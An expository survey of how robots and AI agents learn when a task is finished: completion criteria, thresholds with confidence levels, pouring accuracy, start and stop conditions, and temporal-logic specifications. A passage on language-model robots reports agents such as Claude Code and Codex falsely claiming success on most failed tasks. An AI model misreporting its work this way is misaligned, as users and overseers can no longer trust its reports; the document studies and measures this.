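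A robot that knows only the steps of a task cannot adapt when one of them fails. Mininger and Laird therefore let Rosie learn both tasks defined by a goal and tasks defined by a list of steps. When told to lead a tour, Rosie asks for the goal or the first subtask. The instructor lists steps, such as going to the main office and announcing what it is, and finally says "You are done." Rosie stores the four steps as an ordered list of subgoals. Rosie can tell that it has reached a goal such as the soda being in the garbage by checking the world, but on the tour it has to mark off each step itself.

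By 2022, Rosie could combine both kinds of task in one job. Mininger and Laird (2022), in *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning*, taught it to guard a simulated barracks. Putting away a condiment had an end state (the condiment is in the fridge and the fridge is closed), while the patrol was a loop that ended when the relieving officer appeared. Teaching took 17 minutes. Rosie then guarded the barracks for 28 minutes, with some variations, and asked no more questions about how to do the job. The simulation identified every object correctly, which a real kitchen camera would not do.

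The 2018 version could not learn to prevent something, maintain a condition or maximise a quantity. Much housework takes one of these forms. "Keep the counters clean" means maintaining a condition, and "get them as clean as you can" means maximising a quantity. Neither task has a final state the user could name in answer to Rosie's question.

### What people do with a proposal

Instructo-Soar and Rosie depend on an instructor to read and correct the proposed conditions. In *iRoPro*, Liang, Pellier and colleagues (2021) tested whether people do this. In their system, a user guides the arm of a Baxter robot through an action, and the software compares the scene before and after. Facts true only before the action become conditions for starting it, and facts true only afterwards become its effects. The user can then edit both lists on a screen.

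Twenty-one people took part, and Liang and colleagues excluded one who failed to complete most of the tasks. Of the remaining 20, half received the inferred conditions and half entered all the conditions themselves. After two practice tasks, the participants taught the robot to swap, stack and build with blocks.

People who received inferred conditions tended to leave them unchanged, even when adding a condition would have made the action work in more situations. People who wrote their own took longer whenever they had to create a new action, but they thought about what the action needed and often included conditions that later tasks would need. They were faster on later tasks that required changes. Overall, the two groups took almost the same time, averaging 41.0 minutes with inferred conditions and 41.4 minutes without.

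The experiment had weaknesses. The first five participants all received inferred conditions, and Liang and colleagues added the second group only after noticing that most of the five had not changed them. With ten people in each group and standard deviations of 8 to 11 minutes, the small difference between the average times means little. The conditions people most needed to add were also about when the robot may use an action, such as whether the target position is clear, rather than when it has finished. But it is easy to get into the habit of accepting a plausible list without much thought, and doing so would be just as harmful with a completion criterion.

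Writing conditions from scratch can be unpleasant. Eleven of the 20 participants named assigning conditions as the part they disliked most. An open question in English would spare them the symbols and menus, but they would still have to work out the answer.

Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, start from a list of steps, which people find easier to provide. Such lists tend to contain too much detail. For example, a nurse might tell a hospital robot to collect medication, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. If the patient is in the corridor, a robot that follows the list will pass the patient, go to the empty room and then come back.

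Distill takes the user through five phases. The user first describes the task in ordinary language, then builds a list of steps from a menu. Next, software removes the steps that the robot could work out from later ones. Delivering ibuprofen to a doctor, for instance, implies picking it up and finding the doctor. The user can restore these steps or remove more. In the fourth phase, the user decides whether the robot must perform each remaining step exactly or only achieve its result. Finally, the user groups the steps that can happen in any order.

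Li and Porfirio tested this online with 61 people and a simulated hospital. They gave 30 of them a fixed aim: the patient must have ibuprofen and the intensive-care doctor must have an X-ray file. The other 31 chose their own tasks. A few people dropped out or gave unusable answers.

The table shows averages for people who completed the relevant phases. In the fixed-aim group, it includes only the 21 people whose lists achieved both goals. The last two rows give the number of actions the robot would need after the researchers moved objects around the hospital at random.

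| | Fixed aim | Own task |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the original list | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Steps after the software's cuts | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Steps after the user's changes | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Robot's actions, using the original list | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| Robot's actions, after the fourth phase | 17.8 | 9.5 |

Shorter lists helped most when the hospital had changed. In the original layout, the robot needed 22.3 actions with the original lists and 19.1 after the fourth phase in the fixed-aim group. The other group's savings were smaller and not statistically reliable. Most of the benefit came from the software's cuts, and asking people whether they wanted an action or only its result added little.

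Reviewing the cuts didn't help users correct their mistakes. Of the 28 usable lists in the fixed-aim group, 21 achieved both goals, five achieved one and two achieved neither, and these numbers were the same after users made their changes. The software can remove a redundant step, but if a user has sent the X-ray to the wrong person, it keeps the error.

Distill's users edited the proposals more readily than Liang and colleagues' account might suggest. Among those who chose their own task, 57% changed at least one of the software's decisions, and 40% restored a step it had removed. Perhaps editing was easier because they saw their own steps on a page meant for reviewing them, rather than a list of logical conditions.

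We can't tell whether restoring those steps was a mistake. It sometimes made the robot's plan longer, but a shorter plan is only better if the user doesn't care about the missing step. One participant, who expected the robot to make mistakes without exact instructions, wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me." When people chose their own task, Li and Porfirio had no independent record of the goal to compare with the final list. They also did not test Distill against a robot that simply asks what the goal is, so their study, like iRoPro's, doesn't show whether a proposal or an open question more accurately captures what people want.

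### What language-model robots have kept

Robots that run on language models still need a way to determine when an action is over, but the model now often makes that decision. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a system in which the model predicts an observable outcome for each movement it proposes. After the robot moves, the model compares this outcome with the new camera image and the robot's measured response, then continues, corrects itself or marks the task complete. Like Instructo-Soar, the system has an explicit condition to check, but here the model both writes the condition and judges whether the robot has met it.

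In *From Language to Action* (2026), the model ends a task by calling a software tool named End-Task. This call serves the same purpose as "The operator is finished," which the instructor used to say. The researchers compared the models' assessments with the actual state of the simulated world and found that a model could report success after failing.

*RUIBench* (2026) measured how often two software agents, Claude Code and Codex, made such false reports when controlling robots. Claude Code claimed to have completed 82.1% of the tasks it failed, and Codex 70.9%. The failures were often visible to the camera. An agent can carry out every action correctly and still not complete the task, so telling it when an individual action has failed doesn't always reveal the failure. In one comparison, this feedback reduced false claims only from 87.5% of failed attempts to 81.2%. Automatically retrying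 failed actions reduced them to 75.0% but did not make the agent succeed more often.

*HODAgent* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, adds a final check after the robot has attempted all the planned subtasks. A separate prompt tells a model to review the original request and treat the completed subtasks as attempts rather than proof of success. The model can accept the task as done, report what is blocking it, or set one more goal. This check may well catch a robot that has missed half the counter. It won't help if the request didn't make clear that the user wanted the stains removed as well as the crumbs, because the model has no other information about what the user wanted.

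Some newer systems still show users how they interpreted an instruction. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, which translates an instruction into a formal specification of what must happen and in what order. Before the robot acts, LIMP shows the user the structure of the task, and the user can correct it and have the system try again. LIMP did less well on instructions with implicit preferences, and a specification can be precise and still preserve a wrong interpretation. The reported accuracy covers only LIMP's first translation, before any correction, so it doesn't show how many mistakes users would catch. Users may also find mistakes harder to catch than Instructo-Soar's instructor did, because they have to review the plan before there is a finished result.

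## Turning "enough" into a number the machine can check

Before Rosie could check an answer such as "that they're clean," it would need a quantity, such as the number of specks in each small square of counter, and a threshold, such as two specks. It would also need a tolerated chance of error, because sensors make mistakes and a robot that had to be certain would never stop wiping. If $Q$ is the quantity, $T$ the threshold and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of error, the robot may stop once

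$$P(Q \le T \mid \text{everything it has measured}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $T = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the robot stops when it is at least 95% sure that no more than two specks remain. For an amount that has to reach a minimum, such as water in a glass, the condition becomes $Q \ge T$. Users rarely think about $\delta$, and many would struggle to give $T$. The robot also can't apply the rule unless it can measure $Q$.

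### Asking how to tell

*PUMICE* (2019) describes a phone agent of the same name that learns tasks from spoken instructions and from demonstrations in the phone's own apps. The agent gets the quantity to check and the threshold from the user in a short conversation. Suppose a user tells it to order an iced drink if it's hot. The agent has no test for "hot", so it asks how it can tell. The user replies that it's hot when the temperature is above 85°F, then opens a weather app and points to the current temperature. PUMICE highlights usable values on the screen to make the right one easier to pick. The agent can now test for "hot" by looking up the temperature and comparing it with 85°F.

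The design came from a study of how 58 people phrase such instructions. When they had no relevant screen in view, 33% used unclear concepts such as "hot". When they could see one, only 9% did. A weather app displays the quantity and its unit, so the user only has to add a limit. Using the app also keeps the explanation to things the agent can read. Without it, someone might explain that it's hot when nobody wants soup, which a phone can't check.

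In a separate lab study, ten people tried PUMICE and found it usable. The group was small, and the study doesn't show whether they would still have liked their limits a month later. PUMICE can also reuse a threshold in later tasks. This saves a question, but a threshold that suits one task can be wrong for another, such as when a temperature limit set for ordering iced coffee is applied to running a bath.

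An agent's question can also mention what the agent can detect. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) tested a smart-home system that turns everyday sentences into reminders. In the first study, the system often chose a sensor reading as the trigger when someone mentioned the microwave, even if the reminder needed different logic. In the second, it asked whether to give the reminder when the microwave finished or at a specific time. Questions like this steered people towards triggers the system could support, and the system wrote more accurate code for complicated reminders.

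### Choosing what to measure

Temperature is the obvious measure of "hot", but "clean" has no obvious measure. It could refer to crumbs, stains, stickiness, smell or bacteria, and a counter can be clean by one of these measures and dirty by another. The user and the robot should agree on what to measure before the robot asks "how clean?"

*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls a description *soft* if it allows many valid interpretations, unlike a vague word, which only needs a boundary on a known scale. Its example is the originality of an essay, which might mean new ideas or an unusual style or structure. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed on which descriptions were softer, and the softer ones attracted a wider range of interpretations.

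The AttriFy system is a recent successor to the idea behind PUMICE, but it works on collections of text rather than phones or robots. It estimates how soft a description is to decide whether to ask another question or go ahead. Its questions draw on the texts, so the user chooses between differences that occur in them. AttriFy then writes a short Python program that computes a value for each text, and the user can inspect the values and accept, reject or refine the program.

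Showing people the computed values matters because, as Holter and colleagues point out, users may discover what they meant only when they see their description applied. They may also change their minds. But a system that proposes measures may steer people towards the ones it happens to offer. A weather app that shows only the temperature could do this to a user who cares about humidity. Holter and colleagues compared AttriFy with an ordinary language model in an exploratory study of 32 people, but nobody can score the resulting programs as right or wrong, because each one is an explicit version of what the user meant and there is no independent truth to compare it with.

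A cleaning robot's sensors limit how it can measure "clean enough." Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built a robot that presses white adhesive tape onto the floor, photographs the tape before and after, and scores the floor from 0 to 100 based on the difference. There was no standard for estimating cleanliness at the time, according to SUTD's *How robots can tell how clean is ‘clean’* (2021). Semi-outdoor areas got lower scores, and their coarse surfaces hold on to dust, so less of it comes up on the tape. Moving from one floor texture to another also made the robot detect dirt that wasn't there. The score doesn't measure smell or microbes, which the researchers hoped to add later.

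Wiping robots still tend to stop at a limit that suits the camera. In *Push-Wiper*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm clean ketchup and peanut butter off a table by pushing the mess together with a sponge. The robot photographs the table, makes one push, and repeats until the camera detects fewer than 100 pixels of stain. This removed about 90% of the stained area on average, and a fixed series of finishing steps, including a last wipe over everything, raised this to 99%.

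The robot can check a threshold of a hundred pixels, but Lu and colleagues chose that number, and the user has no say in it. Few users could choose it sensibly, because how much of the table a pixel covers depends on the camera and its distance. For users to set the limit, the robot would have to present it in a form they can judge, perhaps by showing them a photograph of a table that just passes.

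### A dirt limit with a confidence level

*A probabilistic approach to high-confidence cleaning guarantees for low-cost cleaning robots* (Hess, Beinhofer and Burgard, 2014) describes a robot vacuum that cleans to a dirt limit set by the user. Ordinary robot vacuums aim only to cover the floor, but cheap ones drift off course and miss strips, and a single pass can leave dirt behind. The robot in the paper estimates how much dirt is left in each place and goes back wherever the dirt may still exceed the limit.

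The robot divides the floor into small squares and models the number of specks in each with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of things that turn up independently. As it drives over a square, it picks up each speck with a fixed probability. A small metal plate in the suction unit registers specks as they hit it, giving the robot a rough count of what it has collected.

The robot also cannot determine its exact position, so it keeps several hundred guesses, each with a path it may have taken and the dirt that would remain, and favours those that best match its distance and dirt readings. At regular intervals, it looks for squares where the dirt could still exceed the limit at the chosen confidence level and adds them to its route. It finishes when there are none left.

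Here is an invented example of how the limit and the confidence level affect the work. Suppose a square starts with an average of 5 specks and each pass removes each speck with a probability of 60%. After $n$ full passes, the number left still follows a Poisson distribution, with mean

$$\lambda_n = 5 \times 0.4^n.$$

The chance that at most $k$ specks remain is

$$P(Q \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda_n}\lambda_n^{\,j}}{j!}.$$

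| Passes | Average specks left | Chance of at most 2 specks | Chance of no specks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.677 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.953 | 0.449 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.996 | 0.726 |
| 4 | 0.128 | over 0.999 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.051 | over 0.999 | 0.950 |

For "at most 2 specks", the robot needs two passes at 95% confidence and three at 99%. For "no specks", it needs five passes at 95% and, continuing the table, seven at 99%. A user who asks for a spotless floor instead of allowing two specks more than doubles the work, probably without knowing it. The robot could ask whether a couple of specks would be all right if it finished in less than half the time.

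*Efficient Approaches to Cleaning with Mobile Robots* (Hess, 2015) describes the method and its tests in full. The real robot was a Roomba with an added depth camera, gyroscope and laptop. The dirt was coarse flour spread over 25 squares, each 10 cm across. The limit was 5 sensor counts per square, or about 0.8 g of flour, at 99% confidence. Each strategy had ten runs, and a run counted as a success if at least 99% of the squares met the limit.

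| Strategy | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Revisit squares until the limit holds | 10 of 10 | 322 seconds |
| Visit each dirty square once | 4 of 10 | 139 seconds |
| Sweep the whole floor | 6 of 10 | 892 seconds |
| The Roomba's own program | 0 of 10 | 322 seconds (set to match) |

Sweeping the whole floor took almost three times as long as revisiting the dirty squares and still failed in four runs. The robot that revisited squares met the limit in every square in all ten runs, changing its route about 23 times per run. It also succeeded in all 6,000 of its simulated runs, across different rooms and amounts of dirt.

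Ten successes out of ten are too few to confirm a 99% guarantee, and the guarantee also depends on how accurate the robot's starting estimate of the dirt is. In the flour test, the researchers supplied that estimate. In a home, the robot would have to build it from earlier cleaning runs, and could badly underestimate the dirt on a square where someone had just dropped a biscuit.

The confidence level also applies to each square separately. If 25 squares each had a 99% chance of meeting the limit, and the chances were independent, all of them would meet it only 78% of the time ($0.99^{25}$). The real figure would usually be higher, because most squares end up cleaner than they need to be. But someone who agrees to "99% sure" is probably thinking of the whole kitchen, so the robot should make clear whether it means each square or the whole kitchen.

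No user took part in choosing the limit of 5. Hardly anyone knows what 0.8 g of flour per square looks like, so a product based on this method would need a way to help people choose a limit.

### Pouring 200 ml, and pouring "some water"

"Pour 200 ml of water" gives a robot both a quantity and a threshold, while almost any amount would literally satisfy "pour some water". Schenck and Fox (2016), in *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, note that people seldom state volumes and tend to ask for half a cup of coffee or "just a little". Half a cup is a usable threshold if the robot can work out how much the cup holds. Schenck and Fox left such relative amounts to future work and gave their robot targets in millilitres.

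Schenck and Fox's robot used a camera to estimate the volume in the cup as it poured. One neural network labelled which parts of the image were water, another estimated the volume from those labels, and a simple controller adjusted the tilt of the source cup until the estimate reached the target. In 30 pours of between 100 and 300 ml, the robot missed the target by an average of 38 ml. That was good enough for a glass of water, and they observed that even a person has trouble seeing a difference of 50 ml.

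Some robots of the period stopped at a height instead. The drinking assistant in *Acting Thoughts* (2017), built for people with limited ability to communicate, stopped pouring when the liquid passed a level the user had set. A height is easier for people to choose than a volume because they can point to a place on the glass. But the same error in height produces a larger error in volume when the cup is wider. An error of 5 mm is about 14 ml in a cup 6 cm wide and 32 ml in one 9 cm wide. *Accurate Pouring with an Autonomous Robot Using an RGB-D Camera* (2018) reported this effect with real cups. In the worst set of trials for each cup, the average error ranged from 13 to 31 ml, and the widest cup had the largest error.

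Accurate pouring could also be slow. *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (2020) describes an earlier system that combined vision with weight and was accurate to within 5 ml, but took 20 to 45 seconds per pour. People in the paper's dataset took 3 to 9 seconds.

*FlowVLA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) does the whole job without scales. As a robot pours steadily, its view barely changes from one second to the next while the amount in the cup keeps growing, so a vision-language-action model that relies on the current picture has no good way to tell 100 g from 200 g. FlowVLA therefore keeps a separate running estimate of the amount poured, based on the robot's cameras, its joints and the changing force on its wrist.

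Liquid also continues to flow while the robot tips the pot back up. If $\hat M_t$ is the estimated amount poured so far, $\hat T_t$ the amount the robot predicts will still run out, and $g$ the target, the robot starts to tip back when

$$\hat M_t + \hat T_t \ge g.$$

When FlowVLA poured water from a coffee pot, it missed by an average of 7.0 g for a target of 100 g, 13.8 g for 200 g and 18.7 g for 300 g, or 13.1 g overall. When it waited until the amount already poured reached the target, the average error rose to 19.1 g. The general-purpose model it was built on, $\pi_{0.5}$, missed by 66.6 g, and nearly doubling the number of demonstrations didn't help.

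A gram of water is about a millilitre, so 13.1 g is much less than 38 ml, but the two figures come from different tasks. Schenck and Fox's robot started with the cup already in its gripper, whereas FlowVLA had to pick up the pot, pour, and put it down again. Of 123 attempts, FlowVLA completed 64%, and 53.7% were both completed and within 10% of the requested amount. Most of the failures came from not grasping the pot.

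### Limits finer than the robot can measure

Suppose a user asks FlowVLA for 200 g of water, give or take 2 g, for a bread recipe. The robot can represent this request and stop when its own estimate reads 200 g, but its average error for that target is 13.8 g. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 17 g, and the robot would land within 2 g only about 9% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it would need a margin of about 34 g either way.

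Setting the threshold more carefully does not change this. The robot should therefore tell the user before it pours that it can measure 200 g only to within roughly 35 g, and that anything more precise needs a kitchen scale. The user can then accept the margin, provide a scale or do the pouring. If the robot accepts the request without mentioning the margin, its report that it poured 200 g will be misleading, even though its own check passed.

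A minimum is easier to meet than a narrow range. To be 95% sure of pouring *at least* 200 g, the same robot could aim for about 228 g, if the glass has room and nobody minds the extra. The benchmark test of watering plants with at least 60 ml per pot sets a minimum like this. For a maximum, the robot would aim below the limit. So when it asks for an amount, it should also find out whether too much or too little would be worse.

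The right margin also depends on the container. With a top-handled kettle, which pours faster, FlowVLA's average error was 35 g for a target of 200 g and 51 g for 400 g, even though Yang and colleagues had trained a separate model for that kettle. FlowVLA calculates an uncertainty for its running estimate, but its stopping rule compares only the estimate with the target. Hess's vacuum cleaner shows how a robot could use that uncertainty when deciding whether to stop.

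Yes-or-no checks also have a margin of error. *Gensors* (Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets people set up a camera and a vision-language model to answer questions such as "is my room messy?" The paper reports that the model's answers could "flicker", changing from one moment to the next. This is a particular problem for a robot that checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable answer. If the model mistakes a messy room for a tidy one in 10% of its checks, and the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten checks. Requiring two favourable answers in a row would help, but less than if the errors were independent, because a model given the same view will often repeat the same mistake.

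### When the user has no number

Many people can't name a threshold but can recognize a result they like. A robot could guess their standard from who they are, but it can also get a usable answer from them without asking for a number.

One way is to ask the user for examples. In *Gensors*, users describe what they want the camera to look for, and the tool suggests separate criteria that they can edit, test and switch on or off. They can also supply pictures of scenes that should or shouldn't count, and the tool uses these to propose criteria they may have missed. The criteria are often personal. A toddler getting into mischief might mean an unrolled toilet roll in one household and drawing on a sibling's face in another. Someone checking for anything out of place in a room may want the camera to ignore the tangle of power cords.

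In a 12-person study by Liu and colleagues, participants felt more in control with these tools, and found it easier to tell the model what they wanted, than when they could only rewrite a single prompt. The tools also helped them notice criteria they had overlooked. The study measured how people felt about the process more than the accuracy of the finished sensors, and it used models that are now old. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) takes a similar approach to subjective categories of images. A model, instructed to be careful with adjectives, helps the person who owns the category write a structured definition, such as a list of necessary conditions. The definition is meant to let other people rate images exactly as the owner would.

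A user's examples define a boundary only where they fall on both sides of it. From pictures of a spotless counter and a filthy one, the robot can't tell which counters in between are clean enough. Borderline pictures are the most useful, but people are unlikely to think of providing them, so the robot would do better to choose them itself and ask whether each would pass.

Comparisons are even easier for users, who don't need to know the units. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a language model turns remarks made to a robot in physical contact with a person into multipliers of the robot's current settings. "Firmer" becomes a number above 1 and "gentler" a fraction below 1, within limits of about one third and 3. If the robot is pressing with 8 newtons of force, for example, a multiplier of 1.5 raises it to 12. The model can also flag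 a remark for clarification, and it is instructed to ignore statements that contain no directive, such as "I feel fast right now".

A comparison needs a starting point, so the robot must first do something for the user to react to. A comparison also doesn't set a stopping point. If the user says "cleaner than that," the robot can rule out the counter's present state, but it still has to ask whether the next attempt is clean enough.

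The most familiar method is to have the user tell the robot when to stop. *Augmented Kinesthetic Teaching* (2023) describes how this could work when a user teaches a robot to open a bottle and pour from it. The robot twists the cap until the user says "That's enough," and records its gripping force at that moment. Similarly, the robot stops tilting the bottle when the user says "Stop pouring." The user doesn't have to describe the threshold or even know which quantity the robot is recording. The robot can use the stored value next time without asking.

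The robot could wipe one small patch of counter, ask whether it is clean enough, and wipe it again if the user says no. Once the user is satisfied, the robot uses the amount of dirt its camera can still detect there as the threshold for the rest of the counters. This takes a minute or two of the user's time at the start, and then they can go upstairs.

The recorded value may be wrong. A person takes a moment to react, and liquid keeps running after the robot begins to stop, so a robot that records the amount in the glass as soon as the user says "when" will record too little. It should wait until the flow ends, then ask whether the result is what the user wanted. The robot may also have stored the wrong kind of measurement. The grip that suited one bottle cap could crush another, and a user who stopped the pouring at 180 ml may have been judging by how close the liquid was to the rim, so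 180 ml could overflow a smaller glass.

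## Start conditions, stop conditions and time limits

A threshold specifies how clean the counters must be, but not when the robot should start or how long it should keep trying. People usually give these conditions with words such as "when", "if" and "until", which are less exact than they seem. For example, "when it rains" can mean the moment the rain starts or the whole time it lasts. The first meaning is enough for a robot that has to shut a window, but a robot that has to hold an umbrella over someone needs the second, which also suggests when to stop.

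### Moments and periods

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, studied this problem in smart-home rules such as "if the doorbell rings, send an email." They call a trigger an *event* if it happens at a single moment, like the doorbell ringing, and a *state* if it lasts, like rain. Actions also differ in how long they last. Sending an email is over at once, brewing coffee takes a few minutes and ends by itself, and lights that are turned on stay on until another rule switches them off. Given the rule "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm, turn the lights on", some people might expect the lights to go off at four, although nothing in the rule turns them off.

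Huang and Cakmak asked 60 people online when an action would begin under various rules. For "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 46 thought it could begin at any time during the hour. For "if it is raining", only six said at any time during the rain. The others expected it to begin exactly when the rain started (18), within a minute (19) or within ten minutes (17). Both triggers are states and both rules have the same form, so a robot can't work out the start time from the grammar. In a second study, people wrote different rules when asked to produce the same behaviour.

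Better wording can help. In *Language and Temporal Aspects*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023) had 11 Italian speakers with no programming experience choose the wording of rules for 24 everyday situations and explain their choices aloud. "As soon as" made them think of an instant, and "while" of a period. "As long as" also suggested a period but drew attention to its end. One participant said that you can close the umbrella once it stops raining. "If" and "when" were ambiguous. One participant first said "when" meant as soon as something starts, but later used it for something ongoing. With so few people, the study is better evidence of what the words suggest than of how often they cause mistakes.

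A robot told to clean the counters "when breakfast is over" could ask whether to start as soon as everyone leaves the table or at any time that morning. An event can also end a task. Rosie's patrol, for example, ended when the relieving officer arrived.

### The missing "otherwise"

An instruction with a condition can also leave out what to do when the condition doesn't hold. Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, looked for this gap in instructions they collected while designing the phone agent PUMICE. Although every example they had shown participants included an "otherwise" part, 18% of 39 descriptions left it out where it was needed. For instance, "Play upbeat music until 8pm every day" doesn't specify whether the music should then stop or change. Another 33% left it out where a human listener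 would probably fill it in, such as an instruction to request an Uber if the nearest public transport is more than half a mile away. PUMICE therefore guides users to supply the missing part.

*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes Polaris, a tool in which users program a robot by drawing a chart of goals. They can label the line between two goals with a condition the robot must wait for. In one example, a care robot tells a resident that it is lunchtime. The robot fetches lunch if the resident acknowledges the message, and cancels the job and goes home if someone dismisses it. But if the resident is asleep and nobody responds, the robot keeps waiting, because neither condition is met and the chart has no time limit.

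Porfirio and colleagues tested Polaris with 32 people, who had to program a robot to help clear up after a dinner party. The robot had to bring a dirty plate and cup to the participant, wait until both were washed and on the drying rack, and put them in the cupboard. If the participant forgot to include the wait, the robot looked for the dishes where it had put them down. It halted if they weren't there and the participant didn't put them back within a few seconds. Only 14 of the 32 participants wrote plans that could achieve at least three of the job's four objectives. Porfirio and colleagues don't report how many of the failures came from a forgotten wait, but some participants found it hard to think in terms of goals.

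### Writing the order as a formula

*Temporal logic* is a notation for requirements that extend over time. It treats everything that happens as a series of steps, and each basic fact, such as "the robot is wiping", is either true or false at each step. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* sets out four operators:

- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
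- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

This version of "until" is called *strong* because $\psi$ has to happen. The formula is true at step $t$ if $\psi$ is true at some step $j \ge t$ and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $t$ up to, but not including, $j$.

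Let $w$ mean that the robot is wiping and $c$ that the counters are clean. "Wipe until clean" then becomes $w\,\mathbf{U}\,c$, which requires the counters to become clean eventually. If a burnt ring has stained the marble permanently, nothing the robot does can satisfy the formula. A planner with information about the stain would report that the task is impossible, but without that information it might keep the robot wiping forever. A weaker form of "until" does not require $c$ to ever become true, but then the robot can satisfy the formula by wiping forever.

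The formula also places no limit on what happens after the counters are clean, so the robot could carry on wiping them.

To fix both problems, let $t$ now mean that the time limit has passed and $s$ that the user has told the robot to stop. The work should end when any one of the three conditions holds, so let $e = c \vee t \vee s$, where $\vee$ means "or". With $\neg$ for "not" and $\wedge$ for "and", the order becomes

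$$(w \wedge \neg e)\ \mathbf{U}\ (e \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg w).$$

The robot wipes until something ends the work, then stops and does not start again. The time limit will eventually pass, so a permanent stain no longer makes the order impossible. These operators count steps rather than seconds, so a separate timer has to set $t$ to true.

The start condition goes in front. If $b$ means that breakfast is over, the full order is

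$$\neg w\ \mathbf{U}\ \big(b \wedge [(w \wedge \neg e)\ \mathbf{U}\ (e \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg w)]\big).$$

This lets the robot begin at any time after breakfast. To make it begin as soon as breakfast is over, we would replace the first $\neg w$ with $(\neg w \wedge \neg b)$. It also matters here whether $b$ is an event or a state. If $b$ is the event of people finishing breakfast, the robot never starts on a day when the family skips breakfast, because $b$ never happens. If $b$ is the state of nobody being at breakfast, the robot could start at dawn.

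Each part of the formula needs its own answer:

| Part | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| $b$: start condition | When should I start? | As soon as breakfast is over |
| $c$: completion criterion | How can I tell that the counters are clean? | No crumbs and no visible stains |
| $t$: time limit | How long should I wipe before giving up? | Ten minutes |
| $s$: user's order to stop | None, because the designer should build this in | |

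The robot can also satisfy the new formula by running out of time or by stopping when the user tells it to, so satisfying the formula no longer means that the counters are clean. The robot's record therefore needs separate fields for finishing and stopping.

The instruction "Keep the counters clean" has no final state and translates to $\mathbf{G}\,c$. The robot would have to ask how long to keep them clean, and the user might answer "until the guests arrive".

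### A template with a field for timing

Few people could write these formulas. Engineers have a similar difficulty, and NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, lets them fill in a sentence template instead. FRET then generates the formula. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, list its fields, which we could fill in for the counters like this:

| Field | Purpose | For the counters |
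|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode in which the requirement applies | in cleaning mode |
| Condition | What triggers it | upon breakfast being over |
| Component | What must act | the robot |
| Probability | How reliably it must act | (empty) |
| Timing | When the response must hold | within 10 minutes |
| Response | What must become true | the counters are clean |

Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory, in that order. The word that introduces a condition shows whether it is an event or a state. In the formulas FRET generates, "upon" refers to the moment the condition becomes true, and "whenever" refers to every step at which it is true.

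The ten minutes in this template are a deadline, so the robot breaks the requirement if the counters are still dirty when the time is up. The earlier formula used ten minutes as a limit on effort, after which the robot could give up. A user who answers "ten minutes" could mean either, so the robot's question has to make clear which it is asking about.

Chakraborty and colleagues used FRET on a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 requirements in ordinary English, which some of them had helped to draw up earlier from an analysis of what could go wrong. They split some and merged others that turned out to require the same behaviour, which left 117 distinct requirements with the following timings:

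| Timing | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 44 |
| Before some other event | 38 |
| Always | 15 |
| Within a stated time | 10 |
| Eventually | 3 |
| After, never, or at the first moment | 1 each |
| None stated | 4 |

The original English often omitted timing or described it vaguely. An expert on the dressing robot reviewed all 146 requirements before the translation began, then spent about ten hours over ten weeks discussing the unclear ones. This expert and a FRET specialist checked every finished requirement. The team did not record how many points they had to clarify or how much the answers changed.

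The expert gave some answers as numbers, based on experience of running dressing experiments in the laboratory. One requirement called for corrective action "in a timely manner", which the expert set at 30 seconds, though someone with an arm caught in a sleeve might find that too slow. In another requirement, "timely" became five ticks of the model's clock. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, which allows the robot to miss up to one in ten.

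A requirement can specify timing precisely and still be too weak. For example, one requirement was that the robot must have dressed the person correctly before the task counts as complete. FRET's formula for this only fixes the order of the two events, so a robot that never completes the task also satisfies the formula.

Under another requirement, if the task fails or exceeds its time limit, for example because a garment won't move, the robot must pause immediately, then notify the user and request input before continuing. The counter-cleaning robot could handle the burnt ring the same way. But the requirement doesn't specify how long the time limit is, so somebody still has to decide that.

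The researchers had sorted the requirements into six categories. Writing them formally let the researchers check whether any robot could satisfy all the requirements in each category. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it first to use more than one way of communicating if the speech was incomplete or the room was noisy. The robot could not always do both. Four of the six categories also failed the check at the first moment because they left out assumptions about the system's initial state.

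If the timing field is empty, FRET defaults to "eventually". It applied this default to four of the dressing requirements, all about communication and decisions. The default is very lenient, and most people who leave out the timing probably mean "soon". If an order to clean the counters had no stated timing, a robot could satisfy it by cleaning them months later, and until then nobody could prove that it had disobeyed.

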